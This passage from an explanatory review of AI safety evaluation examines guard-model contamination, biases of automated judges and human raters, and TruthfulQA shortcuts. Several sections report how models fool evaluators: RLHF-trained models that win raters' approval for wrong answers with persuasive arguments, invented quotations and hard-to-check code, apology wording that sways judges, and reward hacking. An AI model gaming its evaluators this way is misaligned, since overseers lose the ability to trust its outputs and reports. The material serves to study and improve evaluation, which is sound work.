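The new prompts may be harder than the public ones. Young wrote them for the study and acknowledges a possible bias towards types expected to succeed. The results for the public prompts also show that publication does not make a prompt easy. Averaged over all the guards, error rates were between 8.9% and 27.8% for the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, but about 55% and 57% for two other public collections. One of those collections contains prompts that people used in 2022 and 2023, so developers had years to train on them.

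The new prompts may also follow a different labelling standard. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89 (where 1 is perfect agreement), but each guard has its developer's definition of harm built in. The new set includes a category of borderline cases. One example prompt in the paper asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). A guard could reasonably classify that question as safe.

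Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B had little accuracy to lose on the new prompts, because neither scored far above 50%, the level expected from random guessing, on the public set. Young treats a small fall as a sign of good generalisation and suggests that the two models may suit deployments that expect new attacks. Both beat Qwen3Guard on the new prompts, but their accuracy there was only about 50%. They also failed to pass about a third of the harmless prompts, an error that hardly lowers a model's score on the new set.

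High accuracy on public prompts therefore does not guarantee high accuracy on the study's new ones. The study did not measure how much of Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy is due to memorisation, which would require new prompts that match the public ones in topic, directness, labelling rules and share of harmless items.

### A detector that fell from a perfect score to zero

Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues reported an even larger fall in *GuardNet* (June 2026). The small detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on their own set of 50 prompts but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, which they regard as evidence of memorisation.

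The detector is unlikely to have trained on the 50 prompts themselves, because they were private and a language model had generated them for the study. Neves and colleagues argue that the generating model may have reproduced publicly known patterns, but they did not measure any overlap with the detector's training data.

A simpler explanation is that the two tests involve different tasks. The detector, protectai-v2, is built to recognise prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an application's instructions. The 50 prompts included examples of this, but JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly plain requests for something dangerous, which an injection detector isn't designed to flag. protectai-v2 flagged none of the harmful prompts and only 1% of the harmless ones. It would be the wrong tool for blocking plain harmful requests, but its score of zero is no evidence that it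 had memorised the earlier test.

The F1 of zero is also questionable. The paper presents it as the detector's best F1 over all possible thresholds, but half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67. The zero must come from a single fixed threshold. The paper's own detector, GuardNet, reached a best F1 of 0.714 on this test, compared with 0.67 for flagging everything, and it flagged 53% of harmless prompts to do so.

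Young includes JailbreakBench among the public prompts that guards may have trained on, while Neves and colleagues treat it as unseen by every system they tested, including general language models whose full training data is not public. A test may overlap with one system's training data but not another's, so researchers have to compare the test's publication date and sources with the training data of each model and guard separately.

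A detector can benefit from having trained on other examples from the same dataset, even if it has memorised none of the test items. Ordinary splits allow this because they put part of each dataset into training and part into the test. A stricter procedure trains the detector on every dataset except one and tests it on the one left out. Neves and colleagues report that Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that ordinary splits overstated detectors' AUC by up to 8.4 points compared with the stricter procedure. This error is substantial, but far smaller than the falls in the other two studies.

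### Separating memory from difficulty

A reference system that has not seen the old items can show how much harder the new ones are. Researchers measure how far each arm's score falls from old to new items and subtract the reference system's fall. This is a difference-in-differences estimate:

inflation = (old − new) for the arm − (old − new) for the reference

In the following invented example, each set has 500 items, and the scores are shares of correct answers.

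| System | Old items | New items | Fall | Fall beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained model | 90% | 78% | 12 points | 8 points |
| Base model with external layer | 84% | 79% | 5 points | 1 point |
| Reference system | 70% | 66% | 4 points | – |

On the old items, the preference-trained model leads the externally corrected one by six points, 90% to 84%. The reference system scores about four points lower on the new items than on the old, which suggests that the new items are harder by that amount. This leaves eight points of the preference-trained model's fall, and one point of the externally corrected model's, to attribute to contamination. Subtracting these points from the old scores gives 82% for the preference-trained model and 83% for the externally corrected one, so the preference-trained model no longer leads.

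The estimate is less precise than it looks in the table because it combines the sampling errors of four scores. If those errors are independent, the 95% interval around the eight-point estimate runs from about 1 to 15 points. The one-point estimate for the other arm is indistinguishable from zero. Detecting an inflation of two or three points would require several thousand items.

The method also assumes that, without contamination, each arm's score would have fallen as much as the reference system's. This assumption fails if the reference system scores near chance, because its score then has little room to fall. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B would be a poor reference for Qwen3Guard for that reason. The best reference is a system of similar ability and purpose whose training ended before the old items were published, or one whose training data can be inspected.

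The IBM results allow a rough version of this calculation for w2s-aligner, with the two related datasets as the "old" items, the other four as the "new" ones, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, used as a corrector, as the reference. On the panel of language-model judges, the average win rate on the unrelated sets was lower by 4.2 points for w2s-aligner and 2.0 points for Llama. On the panel of reward models, it was lower by 10.8 points for w2s-aligner and 12.0 for Llama. The estimated inflation is therefore 2.2 points on the first panel and −1.2 on the second, so there is little sign that overlap helped w2s-aligner. However, Llama's full training data is not public and may include the same prompts, in which case the calculation would cancel out any advantage the two systems shared.

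## Experiments on the evaluators: automated judges and human raters

Even if neither system has seen the test questions, an automated judge or a group of people still has to decide which answers are harmful or which of two answers is better. Both kinds of evaluator make mistakes, and these distort a comparison most when they are more frequent for one system than for the other.

### How unequal errors create a difference

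Suppose two systems each give harmful answers to 5% of prompts, and a judge flags 90% of the harmful answers from either system. The judge also wrongly flags 10% of plain harmless answers, but only 2% of harmless answers that open with an apology. If the first system always answers plainly and the second always opens with an apology, the judge flags 14.0% of the first system's answers (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) and 6.4% of the second's (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02). The second system then looks more than twice as safe, even though both give harmful answers at the same rate.

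A judge's errors distort a comparison less when they affect both systems equally. Suppose the true rates of harm were 5% and 10%, and for both systems the judge missed 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. It would flag 14% of the first system's answers and 18% of the second's. The gap would shrink from five points to four, but the ranking would still be correct.

If the judge's error rates are known, a formula recovers the true rate:

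p = (m − f) / (s − f)

where m is the share of answers that the judge flags, s is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and f is the share of harmless answers that it flags. For the plain system this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), which is 5%. For the apologetic system it gives (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), which is also 5%.

The correction needs separate error rates for each system. Using the average false-alarm rate of 6% for both gives 9.5% for the plain system and 0.5% for the apologetic one, which turns a spurious twofold difference into an about twentyfold one.

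Researchers have to estimate the judge's error rates from expert-labelled answers, which takes more labels than one might expect. With 400 random answers from the plain system, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, while counting the harmful answers among those 400 without using the judge would give a margin of 2.1 points. A better plan is to have the experts label 200 answers that the judge flagged and 200 that it passed. In the example, about 32% of the flagged answers and 0.6% of the passed ones would be harmful. Weighting these rates by the shares of all answers that the judge flagged and passed gives 0.14 × 0.32 + 0.86 × 0.006, or 5%, with a margin of about 1.3 points.

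Many papers instead report how often the judge agrees with people. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a study of reward hacking, used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges, and their averaged verdict matched human labels on 92% of the audited examples. Even agreement this high cannot rule out unequal errors. The judge in the example above would agree with experts on 93.8% of answers overall, but on 90.0% of plain answers and 97.6% of apologetic ones. A study that compares two systems should report agreement for each.

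### The apology experiment

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether actual judges have biases like this. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five language models answered the prompts, and the team grouped the answers into 2,303 pairs. Half of the pairs concern child sexual abuse, so the overall results depend heavily on that subject.

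The team then altered the answers in ways meant to leave their safety unchanged. For the apology test, they put a sentence such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of an otherwise unchanged answer. In one example, the apology precedes a set of tweets claiming that aircraft are spraying the public with chemicals. For the length test, they instructed the language model Command R to lengthen each answer without adding information. Other tests added a fake source or a closing offer of further help, or swapped the order in which the judge saw the two answers.

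The team gave each of the 11 judges two tests. In the first, the judge compared an answer with an altered copy of itself and could choose either one or a tie, which was the correct verdict. In the second, the judge compared answers from two different models, and the team measured how much one model's win rate changed when all of its answers were altered in the same way. The second test is closer to a real evaluation. In the table, a positive figure means the judge favoured the apology or the answer shown first.

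| Judge | Apology, near-identical pairs | Apology, two models | Position, two models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −23 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +4 | 66% |
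| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −1 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −12 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |

The paper's best-known finding, that apologetic wording can shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%, comes from the near-identical pairs. When two answers are otherwise the same, a judge that even slightly favors apologies may choose the apologetic one every time. The 98% figure therefore measures how reliably an apology decides between such answers, and is little help in estimating how much harmful content an apology can outweigh. The shift of up to 15 points between two different models better indicates what could happen in a published comparison.

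Agreement with people did not predict resistance to apologies. Llama 3 70B agreed with the human annotators most often, yet it strongly favoured apologies in the near-identical pairs. Command R Plus was the least affected by apologies and tied for the lowest agreement. (Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Command R models, but the same tests also showed the smaller Command R to have a strong bias against apologies.)

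Some of the disagreement between the automated judges and the human annotators may come from their different instructions. When two answers were equally safe, the judges had to call a tie, whereas the annotators were encouraged to pick the better-written one unless the two were very similar. The annotators, unlike the judges, had also received detailed training in what counts as safe.

All 11 judges are now old, so their individual scores are poor evidence about current judges. But a team can easily repeat the test by adding an apology to a few hundred of one system's answers, running its own judge again and checking whether the result changes.

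### Why stock refusals are especially exposed

If a filter replaces every blocked answer with the same apologetic refusal, any bias a judge has for or against that wording will not average out over many prompts.

When the refusal replaces a harmful answer, the judge is right to call the result safe. But when the rival system also gives a safe answer, such as an explanation of why a mixture is dangerous, the two are equally safe and the judge can favor the refusal just for its apology. If a quarter of all comparisons were like this and the judge always chose the apology, the filtered system would gain 25 points of net win rate in harmlessness from its wording alone.

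The problem is more serious if a corrector adds an apology but leaves some of the harmful text in place. Its output would then closely resemble the altered answers in the experiment, and a judge that favours apologies would credit the corrector with a repair it had not made.

The effect should be smaller for a layer that rarely acts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant obtained the 15-point shift by adding an apology to every answer a model gave. If the shift is roughly proportional to the share of answers with an apology, a layer that adds one to a fifth of its answers would gain about three points, which could still decide a close comparison.

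One remedy is to replace every complete refusal, from either system, with the same sentence before judging. This removes differences in wording between a filter's refusals and a trained model's, but it does not address partial refusals or ties between a refusal and an explanation. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking the judge a narrower question, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of which answer is safer. They did not test this, but it would at least let the judge pass both answers.

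### Position and length

Position had an even larger effect than apologies when the two answers came from different models. Swapping the order moved win rates by up to 29 points. The largest shift was with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, which favoured the second answer, while Llama 3 70B favoured the first by 18 points. An evaluation that always shows the preference-trained model's answer first could therefore favour or penalise that model, depending on the judge.

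The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did when they tested the other alterations. This cancels out a constant preference for one position, but it can't recover the verdict an unbiased judge would have given. Suppose one system is better in every pair, and the judge decides 40% of pairs by position alone. Each of those pairs produces one win for each system, so the better system's average win rate is 80% instead of 100%. Researchers should report how many verdicts change with the order, because a high share means the judge can barely tell the systems apart.

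Repeating the judgments in the same order matters less. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between runs, even at settings that should make a model's output repeatable. But no judge's overall win rates moved by more than 0.6 points, evidently because most of the changed verdicts cancelled out.

Length affected the judges much less than is commonly believed. In comparisons of two models, the longer rewrites changed no judge's win rates by more than 2.5 points. In the near-identical pairs, judges that reacted to length mostly preferred the shorter version, and GPT-4 Turbo did so by a net 25 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that earlier studies found a preference for long answers partly because the longer answers in those studies also had more content.

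Their own rewrites may also have changed the meaning slightly. In the example they print, "clear" evidence for the chemical spraying becomes "irrefutable", which a judge could reasonably regard as worse misinformation. The same doubt applies to the fake sources, which lowered some models' scores by up to eight points. False information with an invented citation is arguably more harmful than the same information without one, so a judge that marks it down may be right.

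To adjust for length, researchers can fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdict from which system wrote the answer and the difference in length, then use it to estimate the win rate at equal length. This works if the extra words are padding. If a corrector lengthens an answer by adding a useful warning, the adjustment can understate the improvement. Length alone seems to have little effect on safety judgments, so for those it makes sense to report the unadjusted result as the main figure and the adjusted one as a check.

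### Judges related to the systems they score

A judge may also favour its own writing, a bias called self-preference. The length experiment provides a small test of this because Command R wrote all the longer answers and was also one of the judges. In the near-identical pairs, it preferred its own rewrites by a net 8 points, while most other judges were neutral or preferred the originals. But Llama 3 70B also favoured the rewrites by 8 points, and Command R Plus, which is from the same family as Command R, showed no preference. The result is weak evidence for a slight self-preference.

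Preference leakage is a less direct form of the same problem. The judge is related to the model that produced one system's training data, though it did not write the answers itself. The system may have picked up that model's phrasing and habits, which the judge then rewards. GPT-4's double role in *Aligner* creates this risk.

The cleanest test is to make two students from one base model, train the first on data from teacher A and the second on data from teacher B, and have both teachers judge them. Suppose teacher A prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, while teacher B prefers A's student in 45%. Both judges saw the same answers, so the 15-point gap can't come from the students' quality, and at least one judge's preferences must depend on which teacher's data the student was trained on. If the two teachers are about equally biased, the average of 52.5% is a better estimate of quality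 than either figure alone.

Leakage distorts a comparison most when only one arm was trained on data from models related to the judge, as in *Aligner*'s tests on 11 models. A study can reduce the problem by choosing a judge from a model family that supplied no data to either arm, but developers often disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to confirm this.

Another remedy is a mixed panel that decides by majority. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the panel would be right about 97% of the time. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes.

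Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three kinds of judge panel. One contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller ones. For the third, they picked Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because their position biases pointed in different directions. This panel was the most robust, and it agreed with people 70% of the time, about as often as the best single judge.

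Apologies and position still affected the panel's verdicts, and the members' individual scores suggest why. In comparisons between two models, all three members favoured apologies to some extent, so no opposing bias cancelled theirs. On position, two members favoured the first answer and one the second, so the majority still favoured the first. The team also chose the members by their scores on the same data it used to test the panel, which makes the panel look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

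Results from the two judges in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* suggest that newer models also share mistakes. The judges agreed with each other on 94% of labels. If their errors were independent and equally common, each would have been right about 97% of the time, and their averaged verdict should have matched the human labels about as often. It matched 92% of them. The human labels may also contain errors, but most likely the two models sometimes made the same mistake. Agreement between judges is therefore a poor substitute for checking them against people. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly warn that model-based judging can add uncertainty if researchers don't anchor it to human or task-based checks.

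### Guards and reward models that score themselves

A system and its judge are most closely related when the same model filters the system's answers and scores them. Suppose a base model gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts, and a guard model used as a filter catches 90% of them and never flags a harmless answer. The filtered system still gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts. If the same guard then scores the system, the measured rate is 0%, because any answer it would flag has already been blocked. A preference-trained model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts would score 0.9% if the guard caught the same share of them, and would therefore appear worse than the filtered system despite being better.

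If a different guard also catches 90% of harmful answers and makes its mistakes independently, the measured rates would be 1.8% for the filtered system and 0.9% for the trained one, which restores the correct order. But if the second guard was trained on similar data, it may miss many of the same answers, and the filtered system will again look safer than it is.

Selecting drafts with a reward model has the same problem. If the reward model assigned scores at random, the highest-scoring of eight drafts would still outscore a fresh draft 89% of the time, but people would prefer it only half the time.

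Scoring can also be circular when the same classifier filters the training data and evaluates the resulting models. In *GR-SAP*, Fang and colleagues had models generate their own safety examples, used WildGuard to find the unsafe answers, and had the model write refusals to replace them. They also used WildGuard to score the fine-tuned models. For Llama 3, the average rate of harmful answers was 4.99% when the flagged answers were discarded and 0.58% when they were replaced with refusals.

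Some of that improvement must be real, since the models learned to refuse many dangerous requests. But harmful answers that WildGuard missed stayed in the training data as examples to imitate, and WildGuard would probably miss similar answers in the test. The 0.58% is therefore likely too low, though we can't tell by how much from the paper's results.

Before fine-tuning, the team's four models ranked in the same order by average rate of harm under Llama Guard 3 as under WildGuard, but the two guards' results sometimes differed widely on individual datasets. On BeaverTails, WildGuard classified 31.38% of Mistral's answers as harmful, and Llama Guard 3 only 8.90%. The guards also ranked two safer models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, differently on that dataset. Qwen2.5 had the lower rate of harm under WildGuard but the higher one under Llama Guard 3, at 1.06% compared with 0.46% for Llama 3.

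The team chose WildGuard partly because earlier work, including Young's study of ten guard models, had found it more reliable. But in Young's study, WildGuard's accuracy fell sharply on new prompts. A second guard should score the systems both before and after treatment. Experts should then check a sample of the answers on which the two guards disagree and some that both passed, because checking only the disagreements would miss errors that both guards make.

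### Can preference training teach a model to fool people?

Human raters avoid some of these problems, but they sometimes like wrong answers. This matters particularly for preference-trained models, because RLHF rewards answers that people like. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the training could make a model better at winning approval without making it more accurate.

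One task was reading comprehension, using a dataset called QuALITY. The model received a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and a question with two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. The team could check its choice against the verdicts of several readers who had no time limit. The other task was writing programs for problems from a collection called APPS, and the team could check these programs with an average of 34 tests per problem.

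The team trained Llama 2 7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder 7B for programming, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments for this kind of task and the other on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

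They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers to 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the full passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had answered. The table shows each change from before RLHF to after it.

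| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the change.

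The raters' comments and the models' answers suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations more plausible. After RLHF, the programming model wrote more tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so the students relied on tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

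The raters' errors do not seem to come from lack of effort, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few easily misled people do not explain the result. When the team trained the models on correctness itself, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning as such.

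The effect on a comparison can be large. Suppose two systems are both wrong on 30% of questions, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers from each. If raters also approve 41.0% of the first system's wrong answers and 65.1% of the second's, their overall approval is 75.3% for the first and 82.5% for the second, a gap of about seven points between equally accurate systems.

### The objection to that experiment

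In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human approval can encourage a model to mislead, but dispute that the original study's experiment shows this happening under normal conditions. They had planned to build on the study and found problems in its code.

During reinforcement learning, the code cut each reading passage to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. Since the language model usually had no way to find the right answer and the reward model had no way to recognise it, the main thing left to learn was how to argue persuasively.

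Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose but accuracy did not. Their trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then repeated the training with the general reward, using full passages for both models, a newer base model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, so the new base model or prompt seems to have mattered too.

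According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team regards the limited information as part of the design, since real raters often can't read a long source either. That is true of many raters, but Wen's paper did not mention the shortened passages and presented the setup as standard practice. A developer who noticed that the model could not see the relevant text would normally fix the problem.

The objection is weaker for programming, because most of the problems were intact. The length limits still cut off about a third of the prompts and restricted programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming part of the training, or the human study for either task.

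The experiment supports a narrower claim than the original one. People with access to the full passage approved many more wrong answers from these particular models after RLHF, so approval can rise even when accuracy does not. The experiment does not reliably estimate how often this happens when the model and the reward model have the information they need. The possibility is still enough reason to check correctness directly when comparing systems, wherever the task allows it.

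External correction can have the same problem. Best-of-n selection is also vulnerable to reward hacking, and a corrector can learn persuasive habits from the answers people prefer. A filter that only blocks harmful text is less vulnerable because it does not choose answers for their appeal.

### Confident tone and misleading language

Raters seem to approve answers partly because they sound confident. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. In their own reading task, RLHF made raters more likely to say they were 100% confident that a wrong answer was correct. Among programmers, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew that the problems were hard and that a few tests could not rule out every bug. The payment scheme discouraged raters from choosing the middle of the scale,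 so these figures do not measure exactly how sure they felt.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unsupported claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). After training, more than 80% of answers received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. All four kinds also became more common in a test built around a marketplace.

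Warning raters about overconfident answers would not be enough, because the warning would not cover evasive wording. It would be better to ask raters to mark the claims they could verify and to score those separately from their overall impression. More time and access to sources should also help, although Wen's readers had the whole passage and often used their full three minutes.

### Which people do the rating

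Qualified raters often disagree, even about questions with a right answer. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.63 between different programmers' verdicts on the same programs. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Agreement can be much higher when the subject is narrow and the raters are specialists. The experts who labelled the child-abuse prompts for *Safer or Luckier?* agreed on 97% of them.

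Averaging over many raters removes random disagreement but not disagreement between groups. In a hypothetical example, 60% of younger raters prefer a trained model's blunt answers, and 60% of older raters prefer a corrector's more cautious ones. A panel of 70% younger raters would prefer the trained model by 54% to 46%, and a panel of 70% older raters would prefer the corrector by the same margin. Adding more raters in the same proportions would only make each result look more certain. A study should therefore describe its raters and report results for the main groups separately, particularly on subjects such as offensive language, where standards vary.

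The choice of raters can also favour preference training. A model trained on one group's judgments learns that group's preferences, including its tolerance for certain mistakes. If the same people then compare that model with a filtered base model, their ratings partly reflect how well it has learned to please them. The filtered model lacks this advantage because its filter was not trained on their judgments. Using a guard model to score the outputs it filtered creates a similar bias, but in favour of the filtered model.

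In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues watched how their raters checked programs before they trained the model. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, and the team designed the reward to imitate this habit. The trained model's programs then passed the simple tests that raters wrote in the actual study, even when the programs failed the full set. Raters who checked code differently might have caught more of the errors.

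To avoid judging a model only by the tastes it was trained on, evaluators can recruit raters who supplied no training data, preferably from a different source. Ouyang and colleagues included such raters when they evaluated InstructGPT and found that their preferences were similar to those of the contractors who had supplied the data. This suggests that the results didn't just reflect those contractors' individual tastes, but it is weaker evidence about people in general because the new raters came from the same vendors.

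Hiding which system wrote an answer prevents raters from favouring a name. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's annotation platform did this and randomised the order of the answers. Hiding the source is less effective in comparisons with a filter, because raters will soon recognise a stock refusal that is always worded the same way. Varying the wording of refusals from both systems, or spreading the prompts so that each rater sees only a few, makes the source harder to guess.

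Blinding also doesn't stop persuasive errors from misleading raters, since Wen's raters were blinded too. To catch these errors, a study needs experts to label a sample of each system's answers with no time limit and with access to the sources. The sample should include answers that ordinary raters confidently approved, because persuasive errors would be among them.

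## Measurement studies: truthfulness

Because raters sometimes approve persuasive but wrong answers, most studies of truthfulness check answers against a reference, such as a list of correct answers, a document or an encyclopedia. The reference determines which kind of truthfulness the study measures.

### Accuracy, honesty and faithfulness

Suppose a user pastes in a leaflet saying that a bridge opened in 1932 and asks when it opened. The bridge opened in 1934, and the model learned the correct date during pretraining. If the model answers "1932" as fact, it is faithful to the leaflet but inaccurate, and it is dishonest because the answer contradicts the date it learned. If it answers "1934", it is accurate and honest but departs from the source, which would be a fault in a summary. If the model had learned the wrong date in pretraining, answering "1932" would still be inaccurate but could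 be honest.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a related distinction in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the user's prompt and extrinsic ones contradict the training data or the outside world, but neither category covers honesty.

The treatments differ in which of these properties they can change.

| Treatment | Accuracy | Honesty | Faithfulness to a source |
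|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Can improve recall and teach the model to abstain, but adds few new facts | Can raise or lower it directly | Can teach the model to keep to the supplied text |
| Rewriter | Can add facts, or errors, from its own weights | Leaves the base model's honesty unchanged | Can improve it if the rewriter also receives the source |
| Retrieval-based checker | Can correct claims that its sources cover | Has no access to what the model takes to be true | Can enforce it if the supplied text is what it checks against |

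If an external checker corrects a date in a model's draft from 1932 to 1934, the user gets an accurate answer, but the model is no more honest than before. A study of honesty should therefore report the model's draft as well as the final answer.

### How TruthfulQA works

TruthfulQA, the best-known test of truthfulness, has 817 questions about common misconceptions in 38 categories. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions to draw out imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model makes because they are common in its training text, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles a lot can cause arthritis.

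The team tried its first questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those that the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. It then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The filtering makes the first group unusually hard for GPT-3 in particular. Because that group was chosen partly for GPT-3's failures, almost any change to the model's answers could raise its score there. A comparison of GPT-3 with a treated version should therefore report the 380 unfiltered questions separately.

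In the main format, the model writes a full-sentence answer and people judge whether it is truthful. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful. The judges score informativeness separately. GPT-3 with its best prompt gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

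Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 model to predict the human verdicts. It was right for 90% to 96% of the answers from models it had not seen, and its error rate of 4% to 10% is larger than many of the differences researchers want to detect. The reference answers are also open to dispute. One outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of 100, and the team marked 6% of another person's 250 answers as false, though it suspected that both people had made some mistakes. A lead of two or three points near the top of the scale is therefore weak evidence that one model is more truthful than another.

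### Shortcuts in the multiple-choice version

Many papers use MC1, a multiple-choice version that takes fewer resources to run and pairs one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones. The original method computed the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) explains that people later began to show the model all the options at once. In that format, a model can do well by choosing the odd one out, because several wrong options may paraphrase one another. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% with the question hidden.

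Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers only two options. This removes the odd-one-out shortcut, but the answers can still differ in style. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA's answer pairs, reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. If these openings occur independently within a pair, exactly one answer opens with a negation in 28% of pairs, and that answer is true 84% of the time. A program that chose the negated answer in those pairs and guessed on the rest would score about 60% without reading the questions.

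Preference training may make a model favour cautious or contradicting answers in general, which would raise its score on a truthfulness test even if it had learned nothing about the subject. Evaluators can check for this by running the test with the questions hidden. If the preference-trained model still beats its base model, part of its gain comes from the style of the answers.

TruthfulQA scores also now tend to rise with general ability. In the original 2021 results, larger models were usually less truthful, and the largest model in one family scored 17% lower than one 60 times smaller. By the time of *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the top scorers were often the most capable models overall. A high score may therefore reflect the base model more than any treatment for truthfulness.

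Reducing misconceptions also does not guarantee fewer errors on obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but they prove that a well-calibrated base model will make up answers about facts that follow no learnable pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

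### What the Aligner results on TruthfulQA support

Ji and colleagues used TruthfulQA to check whether their corrector introduced falsehoods. The 7-billion-parameter version raised Alpaca-7B's result by 11.8% and lowered GPT-4's by 1.2%. The average change over 11 models was +4.0%. If these are net changes over all 817 questions, Alpaca gained about 96 questions and GPT-4 lost about ten.

Alpaca's gain is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on a test of this size is at most about seven points. GPT-4's loss could be chance if correction changed the verdict on more than about 3% of the questions. The results therefore support the claim that correction made a weak model more truthful on this test, but they give no evidence that it helped GPT-4. The claim that the corrector markedly improved GPT-4 on all five of the paper's dimensions is contradicted by the paper's own table.

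The gains do not consistently shrink as models get stronger. Llama2-70B-Chat gained 9.1%, while its 7- and 13-billion-parameter relatives gained 1.5% and 1.7%. This counts against the explanation that a small corrector can supply facts that Alpaca lacks but few that GPT-4 lacks. Another possible explanation is that the corrector replaced false answers with vaguer ones, which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. The published table has no separate figure for informativeness, so this remains possible.

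### When a system answers fewer questions

When a system can decline to answer, its ranking can depend on whether the evaluation measures accuracy or precision. Suppose System A answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while System B has a checker that withholds doubtful answers, so it answers 60 and gets 54 right. A has higher accuracy (70% of all questions correct, against 54%), but B has higher precision (90% of its answers correct, against 70%).

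To choose between them, we need to know how much an error costs. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error costs p points, the scores are

A = 70 − 30p and B = 54 − 6p

A and B score the same at p = 2/3, and B scores higher when the penalty for errors is larger. If B is simply A with a checker attached, the checker withheld 16 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. Showing those 40 answers to the user would be worthwhile only if an error does less than two thirds as much harm as a correct answer does good. Withholding 40 answers at random would have left precision at 70%, so the checker did add information.

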